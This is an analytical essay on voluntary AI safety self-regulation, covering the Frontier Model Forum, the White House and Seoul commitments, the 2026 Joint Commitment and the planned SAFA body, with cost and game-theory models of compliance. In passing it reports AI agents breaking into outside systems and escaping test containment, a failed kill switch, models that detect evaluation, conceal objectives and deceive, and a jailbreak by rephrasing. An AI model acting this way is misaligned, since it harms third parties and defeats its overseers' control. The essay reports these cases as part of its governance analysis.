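Also in July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit association of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models. To join, a company had to develop and deploy such models, show a strong commitment to safety and be willing to contribute to joint projects. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum publishes technical reports on how to put safety policies into practice, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities.

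The Forum therefore had an entry requirement, like the early New York Stock Exchange, but far fewer rules. A company had to show its commitment to safety to join, but the founders announced no inspections, fines or procedure for expelling a member whose commitment faded.

The Seoul commitments, which 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East accepted at a summit in May 2024, were more specific. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set out the level of risk the company considered intolerable and how it would stay below it. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Four more companies signed later.

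Each company set its own limits under the Seoul commitments, and no outside body had to approve them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published safety frameworks in 2025, while 20 had signed the commitments. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft in February 2025. It promised a final version within three months, missed that deadline and published it in August. Neither xAI nor the companies that published nothing faced a penalty.

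An executive order of June 2026 added a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the federal government access to models before release. Wang and colleagues found that by the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only two of the 16 White House signatories that already had agreements letting the US AI Safety Institute test their models. The institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Government testers are more independent than a company's own staff, but they can examine only what the company chooses to show them, and a company that declines breaks no rule.

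### How well did companies keep the White House commitments?

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own published documents showed it had met. To earn the point for empowering its trust and safety teams, for example, a company had to name such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, using documents published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 pairs, about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

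The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points, or 83 percent. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, with 13 percent.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. This commitment had three indicators: cybersecurity practices, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights. Eleven of the 16 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two points each, and Google and Amazon earned one each, for a total of eight points out of a possible 48, or 17 percent. The paper gives 22.9 percent in one passage, but the companies' individual scores add up to 17 percent.

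A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Companies have good reason to keep their defenses secret, and only one of the eight commitments required them to report publicly. Some of the 11 also developed few models of their own. Still, three companies described their precautions well enough to earn two points, so companies could disclose something without helping thieves.

Other scores were probably too generous. The average for watermarking and other ways of marking AI-made media was 92 percent, but companies that made no audio or image models got those points automatically. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps them advertise. Sharing nonpublic safety information with the government doesn't attract customers, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had done it.

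The study also cannot show how much the commitments changed what the companies did, because nobody recorded what they would have done otherwise. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories of future commitments report publicly after six months on what they did to meet each promise and whether they would have done it anyway.

### Did the Forum make its members more careful?

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores. They averaged 74.4 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7 percent.

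Some of the gap came from the scoring method. One of the 30 points went to companies that belonged to a body that shared information about risks, and the researchers awarded it largely for Forum membership. But that point could account for at most 3.3 percentage points of a gap of almost 34.

Membership may have helped in other ways. The Forum's technical reports explain how to carry out the kinds of promises companies made in Washington and Seoul, and its staff can share good practice. The four founders, who had belonged for 17 months when the scoring ended, averaged 78 percent. Amazon and Meta, which had belonged for seven months, each scored 67 percent. Membership could have gradually improved companies, or the most committed companies could have founded the Forum and the others joined later.

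The second explanation probably accounts for most of the gap. The Forum admitted only companies that built frontier models and could already show a commitment to safety. Four of the six are very large companies, and the other two, OpenAI and Anthropic, had the backing of very large companies, which makes it easier to publish long safety reports. All six were among the first seven companies to sign the White House commitments, and Amazon and Meta signed before they joined the Forum. The seventh, Inflection, never joined the Forum and scored 37 percent, but it is a poor comparison because it lost most of its staff to Microsoft in early 2024.

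A better test would compare companies before and after they joined, as researchers did with the chemical industry's Responsible Care program. Nobody has done this for the Forum, and the result would be weak because only two companies have joined since its founding.

King and Lenox measured toxic emissions in their study of Responsible Care, whereas Wang and colleagues scored companies on published evidence of good practice. A company that is more open than its rivals about its safety work can therefore score higher and still build a more dangerous system.

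### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Most of the large developers' safety frameworks allow them to do less if competitors do less. OpenAI can adjust its requirements under its 2025 framework if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Under its framework, Meta assesses whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a danger that a rival's model already poses counts for less.

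Anthropic's 2024 policy contained a similar clause. Anthropic argued that it would add little to a danger a rival had already created. In February 2026 the company went further and dropped its pledge to stop training models whenever it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It promised instead to delay development if it believed it was leading the field and the risk of catastrophe was significant. It said that a careful developer that stopped alone would leave the field to less careful ones.

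Defenders of these clauses have a reasonable case. If a rival has already released a model that helps criminals break into computers, a second company may protect few people by withholding its own. But the clauses can also spread a single lapse. If one developer releases such a model without safeguards and a second loosens its safeguards in response, a third that would have kept its safeguards against one careless rival now faces two, and has a better excuse to loosen them.

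Fear of setting off such a chain may not deter the first developer, since most of the added risk would fall on the public.

### What did companies do in 2026?

California has given the companies' own policies some legal force. Since January 2026, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California implements the law will matter for AI governance across the United States and abroad. But a company that can be fined for breaking its own policy has a reason to promise less or to word its promises vaguely.

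The first public dispute was about vague wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework, and therefore the law, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity. The group argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting against its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI did not have them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. OpenAI may have been right about what it meant, but it is hard to show that a company has broken a rule when the company wrote the rule and can explain afterward what it meant.

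More serious failures followed. During a security test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got from test environments onto the internet and entered other organizations' systems without permission, and that Meta disclosed a testing incident too. In 2023 these companies had promised to test their models for such abilities, but not to keep the tests contained, so they could harm outsiders without breaking that promise.

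All three companies belonged to the Forum by 2024, and a high score for published good practice did not prevent this kind of failure. The incidents are not good evidence that members are more careless than other developers, because members run some of the most capable agents, and outsiders know about many of the incidents only because the companies disclosed them.

The New York Times then reported that OpenAI's leaders had disregarded internal safety warnings months before the Hugging Face break-in. According to Duball's summary of company emails seen by the newspaper, executives pushed for faster testing, which went ahead without appropriate security checks. OpenAI had the highest total of any company in the White House study, but it did not earn the point for empowering its trust and safety teams to overrule such pressure, one of the few areas where it did badly.

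OpenAI now faces a class action in California over the break-in. The plaintiffs rely on state law, including a computer fraud statute, so a court would award any damages, rather than a body that OpenAI had joined.

### The "morally binding" agreement

President Trump met the companies' leaders at the White House on September 29, 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which news reports also call the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign it.

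Mascellino describes four layers of control. A company should monitor a model's abilities and its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and after release. A separate internal team should check that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds. An independent outside auditor should also check the controls. An independent committee of the company's board should receive reports from all three and make sure the company acts on them. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

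The outside auditor must judge whether the controls work, which Responsible Care's auditors mostly did not do. But the auditor may have little independence. According to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and need not publish the findings. If so, a company could keep bad results private, and no other signatory would learn that it had broken its promise.

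The White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. Duball points out that he did not name the Federal Trade Commission, which is best placed to hold the signatories to the agreement because it can treat broken public promises as deception.

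People who welcomed the agreement disagreed about what it was. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The text allows both readings because it mentions that the measures might eventually become law but commits nobody to seeking that.

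Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, considers the agreement in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation, though one that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. The White House commitments of 2023 better support Pascal's view, since they too had prominent signatories and no monitoring, and the average company could document only about half of what it had promised. The new agreement is more precise, however, and a board committee may find a bad audit harder to ignore than a general pledge.

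### Meta signs, but rejects coordination

Meta's signature was a surprise. In mid-September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had said that each company was responsible for making its own technology safe, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). Amodei had just called for developers to slow down together, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Musk had supported the call.

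Zuckerberg was blunter in an NBC News interview, which The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) quoted on September 26. "I don't think that we need some kind of industrywide coordination," he said. He thought each lab should take the time it needs when it sees a problem, and that there was "plenty of commercial incentive to get this right". Three days later, Meta signed the Joint Commitment.

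The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because each company carries out nearly all of the agreement separately, with its own auditor and board. Only the promise to meet regularly about standards involves coordination, and it does not oblige anyone to accept the resulting standards. After the meeting Zuckerberg, like Amodei, called the agreement "a start", but they may have had different next steps in mind.

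Zuckerberg's view that a company can stop by itself has some support. TechSpot also reported that OpenAI paused training after a model escaped containment and its kill switch failed. But OpenAI acted after the failure, and a commercial incentive that works only once something has gone wrong does little for the people harmed by the first failure. Commercial pressure also works best on harms that customers notice, such as a chatbot's bad answers, and customers can't see that a developer tested its agents carelessly.

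### The plan for SAFA

SAFA, the developers' planned standards body, is meant to do more than the Forum. The idea began in July 2026, when Hassabis proposed that the United States create a body, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful systems before release. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

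Google, Anthropic and OpenAI first wanted a body with federal oversight. 李 writes in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, that the White House considered a joint public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the work stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed it. Stan gives a slightly different explanation, that the draft did not win enough support inside the administration. The White House then told the three companies to reach agreement within the industry before the government went any further.

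SAFA has no government oversight, though its founders originally wanted it. Zuckerberg and Huang opposed the version with state backing, and days after news of the private version broke, they signed a Joint Commitment with no enforcement.

The companies hope to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its planned work includes:

- supporting outside testing of models before release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
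- spelling out how companies should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made
- accrediting independent auditors and audit firms.

One of the main weaknesses Wang and colleagues found in earlier commitments was that nobody could tell exactly what some of them required. Clear instructions for carrying them out would address this. The Joint Commitment also leaves a company free to hire a friendly evaluator with no qualifications, a gap that accrediting auditors could fill. Accreditation would work only if companies agreed to use accredited auditors, and an auditor could still fear losing a client.

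The founders had not settled whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI already does some testing, but some people in the planning group think it lacks the resources to keep up as models grow more complex. They favor having SAFA run additional tests, but nobody has decided how the two bodies would divide the work.

The group had also discussed possible leaders for SAFA, including Sriram Krishnan, a former Trump adviser on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, were possible scientific advisers. The group had not yet contacted some of these people. A well-known chair from outside the industry could make SAFA more credible, but the *News of the World* misled Britain's Press Complaints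 Commission even though the commission had an outside chair and a majority of public members.

The founders have not decided how membership would work or who could join. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations. Some people in the industry fear that SAFA will become a barrier to entry that keeps such competitors from helping to write the standards. Aiden Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez has a commercial interest in the argument, but Cohere does not refuse all rules, since it signed the White House and Seoul commitments.

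A person who had worked with the Forum had a different doubt, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating a new institution without solving the problem. Bill Gates also said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI.

Leaving Meta out became harder to justify within weeks. On October 13, *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Meta had caught up with the leading developers. It argued that this ended any hope of developers jointly slowing frontier AI, because coordination fails if one party does not comply. Under the reported plan, a Meta model could later come under SAFA's standards if it crossed the group's threshold for a frontier model. The plan does not yet explain how a body without government powers would apply those standards to a company that had not joined.

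## What would an AI developer lose by breaking or leaving a shared standard?

A developer expelled from SAFA under its founders' current plans would keep its customers, chips and staff, and could release its next model immediately. Its incentive to comply would have to come from the smaller benefits of membership, or from consequences that a careless developer faces whether or not it is a member.

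Under the compliance condition, a company follows a rule if the cost of doing so, C, is no more than p × (V + F), where p is the chance of punishment, V is the value of membership and F is any fine.

### What membership would bring

A developer outside the group would learn about threats later than members. The Frontier Model Forum's members already share information about attacks and vulnerabilities, and SAFA plans rules for reporting incidents. Nobody has published an estimate of what this information is worth, but the cost of replacing it gives a rough idea. If an expelled developer had to hire 50 more security specialists at $1 million a year each, it would spend an extra $50 million a year. It might need fewer, because a flaw in software that all the developers use endangers all of them, so its former partners would still have reason to warn it.

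Members would also vote on the rules. A vote matters most when the rules bind a company whether or not it votes, and a company that left SAFA would lose its vote but also escape the rules. If Congress later wrote SAFA's standards into law, though, that company would have to obey rules its rivals had written.

A member's reputation is harder to value. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). At about $17 billion a quarter, its annual revenue would be $68 billion. If expulsion cost a company of that size 1 percent of its sales, it would lose $680 million a year, far more than the threat information is worth.

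Customers might not react even that strongly. In September 2026 Anthropic released updated models, partly in response to complaints that earlier ones refused legitimate requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The company said medical and biology questions would trigger 85 percent fewer interventions. Fewer false alarms don't necessarily mean weaker protection, but these customers were complaining about too much caution.

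| What a member has | Rough yearly value to a company with $68 billion in sales | Could it have the same outside? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared threat information | $50 million, if 50 specialists could replace it | Much of it |
| A vote on the rules | Little, unless the rules become law | No |
| The good name of a member | $680 million for each 1 percent of sales at stake | Partly, by inviting outside evaluators |
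| Customers, chips, staff and the right to release models | The whole business | Yes |

### What a delay would cost

Suppose a SAFA standard required outside tests that delayed a new Anthropic model, and the delay cost 5 percent of a quarter's revenue, or $850 million. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's third-quarter growth at 45 percent, or almost 3 percent a week. If the delay stopped all of that growth, the loss would reach 5 percent in a little under two weeks. If the new model accounted for only half the growth, it would take about three and a half weeks.

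If the company had a 50 percent chance of escaping punishment for skipping the tests, losing membership and paying fines would together have to cost it $850 million ÷ 0.5, or $1.7 billion (2.5 percent of a year's sales), to make it wait. The table shows how this sum changes with the cost of the delay and the chance of punishment.

| Chance of punishment | Delay costs $170 million (1% of a quarter) | Delay costs $850 million (5%) | Delay costs $1.7 billion (10%) |
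|---|---|---|---|
| Nine in ten | $190 million | $940 million | $1.9 billion |
| One in two | $340 million | $1.7 billion | $3.4 billion |
| One in ten | $1.7 billion | $8.5 billion | $17 billion |
| One in fifty | $8.5 billion | $42.5 billion | $85 billion |

An AI developer would be unlikely to lose much in fines. SAFA's founders have not announced any power to fine, and the British press body IPSO can fine a publisher no more than £1 million.

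A developer that resigns openly is certain to escape punishment, so it will stay only if membership is worth at least as much as the delay costs. If the delay costs $850 million and the threat information is worth $50 million, the reputation that comes with membership would have to be worth the other $800 million, or about 1.2 percent of a year's sales. The company would make the same calculation before the next delay.

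The $850 million may be too high, since some customers would buy later. On the other hand, Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, and a company that has already committed to its computers saves little by selling less. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, adds that a developer that releases later than its rivals may lose the investors who would fund its next model, as well as revenue.

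Pausing also sets a developer back more than it used to. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At that rate, a one-month pause would lose about as much progress as a two-month pause would have before. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors in its stock-market filing that it will lose to its rivals unless its models take over the work of improving their successors. He also concludes from the filing that Anthropic will host outside evaluators even if other developers don't, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

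### Who could see a breach?

Anyone, including competitors, can test a model once it has been released. Amazon's researchers tried Anthropic's Fable model after its release in June 2026 and found that rephrasing a question could get it to reveal information about software vulnerabilities, according to media reports summarized by Fortune (2026). They took the finding to the White House, though some reports say they told Anthropic first, and the government imposed an export control. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary from the same month, describes a federal order of June 12 that suspended Anthropic's two most powerful models. Amazon owns part of Anthropic but also sells competing models, so its motives were open to question. Both companies belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, but the penalty came from the government.

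Competitors cannot test a model that a company is still training or uses only internally. METR's work at Anthropic shows the staff time and access an outside review can take. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

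At that rate, 15 people could study the same question at six developers all year round, so staffing is a smaller obstacle than secrecy. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, while METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said this information was confidential and could help other developers move faster.

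That concern is reasonable, and it would be more serious in SAFA, whose members are those other developers. Members judging a rival would have to either see its secrets or vote without the best evidence. American nuclear plant operators could inspect one another more comfortably because most of them sold electricity in separate territories. SAFA could leave inspections and verdicts to independent staff, but its members would then have to accept a company's expulsion on evidence they could not see.

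Even full access may not settle whether a company has broken a rule. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, which METR read, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. Its own later estimate of how fast the models were improving was about two, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

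In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. That finding is useful as a warning, but a disciplinary committee would need a firmer one to expel a member.

Publicity may work where a formal charge would fail. On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended stock-market filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, and said it had not yet observed that much acceleration from current models. The company may have planned to say so anyway. METR (2026), a review published in May, had already found that an earlier Anthropic report did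 not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic still let METR back in that summer, which suggests a company can tolerate public criticism without any club's rules forcing it to.

Outside review depends heavily on that willingness. After a review of Anthropic in 2025, METR's staff acknowledged that their practices would not be robust against a developer trying to game them. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found a similar weakness in methods for monitoring and controlling how people use models after release. Commercial technology already exists for 15 of the 20 methods examined, but they are reliable only if the company running the model cooperates.

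A developer may also break a standard without knowing it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) notes that recent models detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behavior. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline. A company can't report a problem that its tests miss, and the threat of expulsion would not deter an unintentional breach.

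The chance of detecting a violation may be high once a model is on sale. It could be far below one in ten during training and internal use, although nobody has measured it. The most important safety rules may well be about training and internal use, because a company's own agents can do damage before it sells them, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

### Developers outside the club

Detecting violations doesn't matter for a company that never joined. The strongest models that anyone can download come from Chinese developers, who are not among SAFA's founders. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculated on December 3 that the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months.

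If a SAFA member with a three-month lead waited a month for outside tests, it would lose a third of that lead. The loss would be greatest for a member whose customers could easily switch to a downloadable model, which is often cheaper.

Open models also limit what the rules can achieve. Once a developer publishes its weights, users can run the model on their own machines, outside any controls a cloud company might apply. Ansari found that users can also remove the safeguards built into a model by training it further. If an open model matches a capability six months after a member withholds it, the standard has delayed public access by six months. That delay can give software companies time to find and fix flaws before attackers can exploit them with the same tools. But the public gets most of the benefit, while the member bears the losses from the delay.

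### Would a careless developer suffer anyway?

Defenders of self-regulation can reply that this sum leaves out most of what deters a careless company, including accidents, angry staff, nervous investors and lawsuits. Some of these losses are very large, but they help sustain a shared standard only if a company can't escape them by leaving, or if membership makes them larger.

An accident at one developer can harm all of them, much as a meltdown at one nuclear plant would hurt every operator. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, politicians and the public had reason to doubt every company that ran similar agents. It's hard to measure how much this hurt companies that had no similar incidents, because few of the leading developers were in that position. Anthropic, Google and Meta all reported that their own models had entered outside systems during tests.

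An example with invented numbers shows how shared reputation works. Suppose a serious accident would cost the industry $20 billion in lost sales and tighter rules, and the developer that caused it would bear 30 percent. A precaution that costs that developer $850 million would lower the chance of an accident by 10 percentage points. The precaution would be worth $2 billion to the industry but only $600 million to the developer, so the developer skips it. The other developers would gain the remaining $1.4 billion, so they have good reason to insist on it.

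Shared reputation therefore gives members a motive to inspect and punish one another, which raises p. But it adds nothing to V, because a company that leaves the club still bears its 30 percent if it has an accident and still suffers when someone else has one. This motive is also weak among outsiders. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic planned to tell investors about public hostility to AI. Such hostility may hurt companies that sell subscriptions more than a developer that gives its model away.

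### Staff and investors

Employees can punish a careless developer by leaving. An Anthropic researcher quit in 2026 and warned that the leading labs were "gambling with our lives", according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*. The State of AI reports that the researcher, Coxon, had joined because of the company's reputation for safety, and thought its safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving ahead. A developer with a bad record may therefore find it harder to hire people who care about safety, whether or not it belongs to SAFA.

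Membership could give employees better information about how careful their company is. People outside a company rarely know this, so its staff would learn something new if competitors who had seen the evidence publicly expelled it. An independent evaluator can give them much the same information without a membership body, as METR did. And Coxon's complaint was about competition among all the labs, which a single company can't fix by behaving well.

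Investors have reasons both to support and to resist strong safeguards. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* lists ways a safety failure could hurt shareholders, including legal liability, slower releases and lost trust among business customers. It also advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could delay products or limit what the company earns from its best models. An investor worried about both might sell after an accident but also object to an $850 million delay.

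Anthropic's shareholders can sell their shares but have little power to overrule the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its founders' company 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. A separate trust, whose members are supposed to have no financial interest, can elect a majority of the board. This arrangement, which does not depend on SAFA, protects a careful management from impatient investors, but it also protects a careless one from investors who want more caution, unless the trust acts.

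### The model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do. No membership body required OpenAI to shelve the model, and the company released a later one, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

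Defenders of voluntary restraint can fairly treat this as a costly act of caution. It also affects whether complying with a standard is worthwhile, because only the cost beyond what a company would accept for its own reasons counts. If OpenAI would have held back a deceptive model anyway, a rule against releasing it adds no cost. Suppose a delay costs $850 million, of which the company would have accepted $600 million on its own. The standard then adds $250 million, so at even odds of punishment, the loss of membership and any fines need to total only $500 million to deter a breach.

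A shared standard changes little when it only requires what a developer would do anyway. It matters when the developer would rather go ahead, for example with a model that sells well but whose faults would mostly harm people other than its customers. OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold back a deceptive model that ignores instructions, because customers would find it a nuisance. The episode is weaker evidence of how a developer would handle dangers that customers never notice.

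### Lawsuits and regulators

Regulators can use consumer-protection law to penalize companies that break their promises. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, and reportedly sought documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. If a developer advertised its SAFA membership while secretly breaking the rules, the commission would have a clearer promise to enforce than a general pledge to be responsible.

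Membership would increase the expected penalty in that case, though a government agency would have to impose it. The increase would no longer apply to new conduct once a company resigned publicly and stopped making the promise, but the company could still be penalized for what it had said as a member.

In its suit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, California alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI*. A developer outside SAFA whose agents did the same thing could expect a similar suit. A written SAFA standard might even count against that developer, because a plaintiff could cite it as evidence of what careful developers do. A developer that left SAFA would still face the risk of a suit, as would a member that ignored the standard.

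Lawsuits deter moderate harms better than catastrophes. Thomas argues that developers will discount the cost of a disaster because they could not pay for it. Suppose a company worth $200 billion has a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, but the owners can lose no more than the company's value, so their expected loss is only $2 billion.

Insurance would not close the gap. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI accident. Private insurers of American nuclear plants offer policies of only $500 million, according to Thomas, while airlines insure a single aircraft for $750 million to $2 billion. The government provides additional cover for nuclear plants.

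### What models of an AI race assume

Game theorists have studied whether voluntary promises could work among competing developers. Han and colleagues (2020), in *To Regulate or Not*, model a race in which two developers compete for a prize. A developer that takes precautions moves at normal speed, while one that skips them moves faster but may suffer a disaster and lose everything it would have won.

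Suppose a careless developer moves one and a half times as fast as a careful one and has a 50 percent chance of disaster. Suppose also that the prize is worth 100 in the time a careful developer needs to win it. If we ignore smaller costs and earnings along the way, each developer can expect the following.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Careful developer earns | 50 | 0 |
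| Careless developer earns | 75 | 37.5 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma again. If r is the chance of disaster and s is a careless developer's speed relative to a careful one's, the dilemma arises when r is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s). At a speed of 1.5, the range is 33 to 78 percent. Above the range, developers learn to be careful without help, because carelessness is rarely profitable. Below it, two careless developers earn more on average than two careful ones, since they finish sooner and rarely fail.

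In *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development*, Han and colleagues (2022) asked how to prevent harmful races without stopping useful ones. Punishing every risky developer can hold back innovation when the risk is low. They found it works better to let developers choose whether to promise to be safe, and to punish only those who break the promise. Either the other developers or an institution could do the punishing, and the approach led to socially beneficial outcomes in all the short races they considered.

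That result supports a body like SAFA, but only if its sanctions outweigh the gain from a breach. In the example, a developer gains 25 by breaking its promise, so the penalty must exceed 25 if every breach is punished. If only half are punished, it must exceed 50, which is half the value of the prize.

A careful developer also earns nothing if its rival never made the promise and is careless. One remedy is to require members to be careful only if everyone else has joined. An outsider then earns 37.5 instead of 75, so it would do better to join and earn 50. This works with two developers, but with six members and one determined outsider, the same condition would free all six from their promises.

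The model's most important omission is harm to the public. It assumes a disaster harms only the developer that caused it, so a 20 percent chance of disaster looks worth taking. In the time two careful developers take to finish one race and earn 50 each, two careless ones finish one and a half races and earn 60 each. A fifth of the careless races end in disaster, so the pair's combined gain of 20 comes with an average of 0.3 disasters. If each disaster also did the public harm worth more than about two-thirds of the prize, that harm would outweigh the gain, but neither developer would have any new reason to slow down.

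## What could make membership worth keeping for an AI developer?

In June 2026 Anthropic had to temporarily disable its two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon's researchers had taken a finding about Fable 5 to the White House, and the Commerce Department then imposed export controls that blocked foreign nationals from Anthropic's best models. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating the models' release with no established rules to go by, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). OpenAI hoped to avoid the same treatment, so it first offered GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. Both companies objected that the government's moves were excessive for the safety problems it had identified, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* reported.

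Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call". A developer might accept a standards body's tests if passing them determined when it could release a model. SAFA cannot offer that, because it has no agreement with the government. Other proposals would raise the value of membership (V), the chance of punishment (p) or the fine (F).

### Tests before release

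Hassabis published his plan on July 14, 2026. Developers would pay for a standards body, and most of its board would be independent of them. At first, developers would voluntarily share each frontier model up to 30 days before release, and the body would test it for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for deception. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a developer would have to pass them before deploying a model in the United States.

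In the voluntary stage, V would consist mostly of prestige. Hassabis told Axios that being tested would show that a developer mattered, which was "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have". That prestige would have to be worth a lot to outweigh the cost of delaying a release. If the tests delayed a new Anthropic model by a full 30 days and all of the company's growth depended on that model, the delay would cost about 11.5 percent of a quarter's revenue, or $2 billion, at its growth rate in the third quarter of 2026. The cost would be about $1 billion if half the growth depended on the model, and lower still if the tests ran alongside the company's own. But the company would have to weigh prestige against delay again at every major release.

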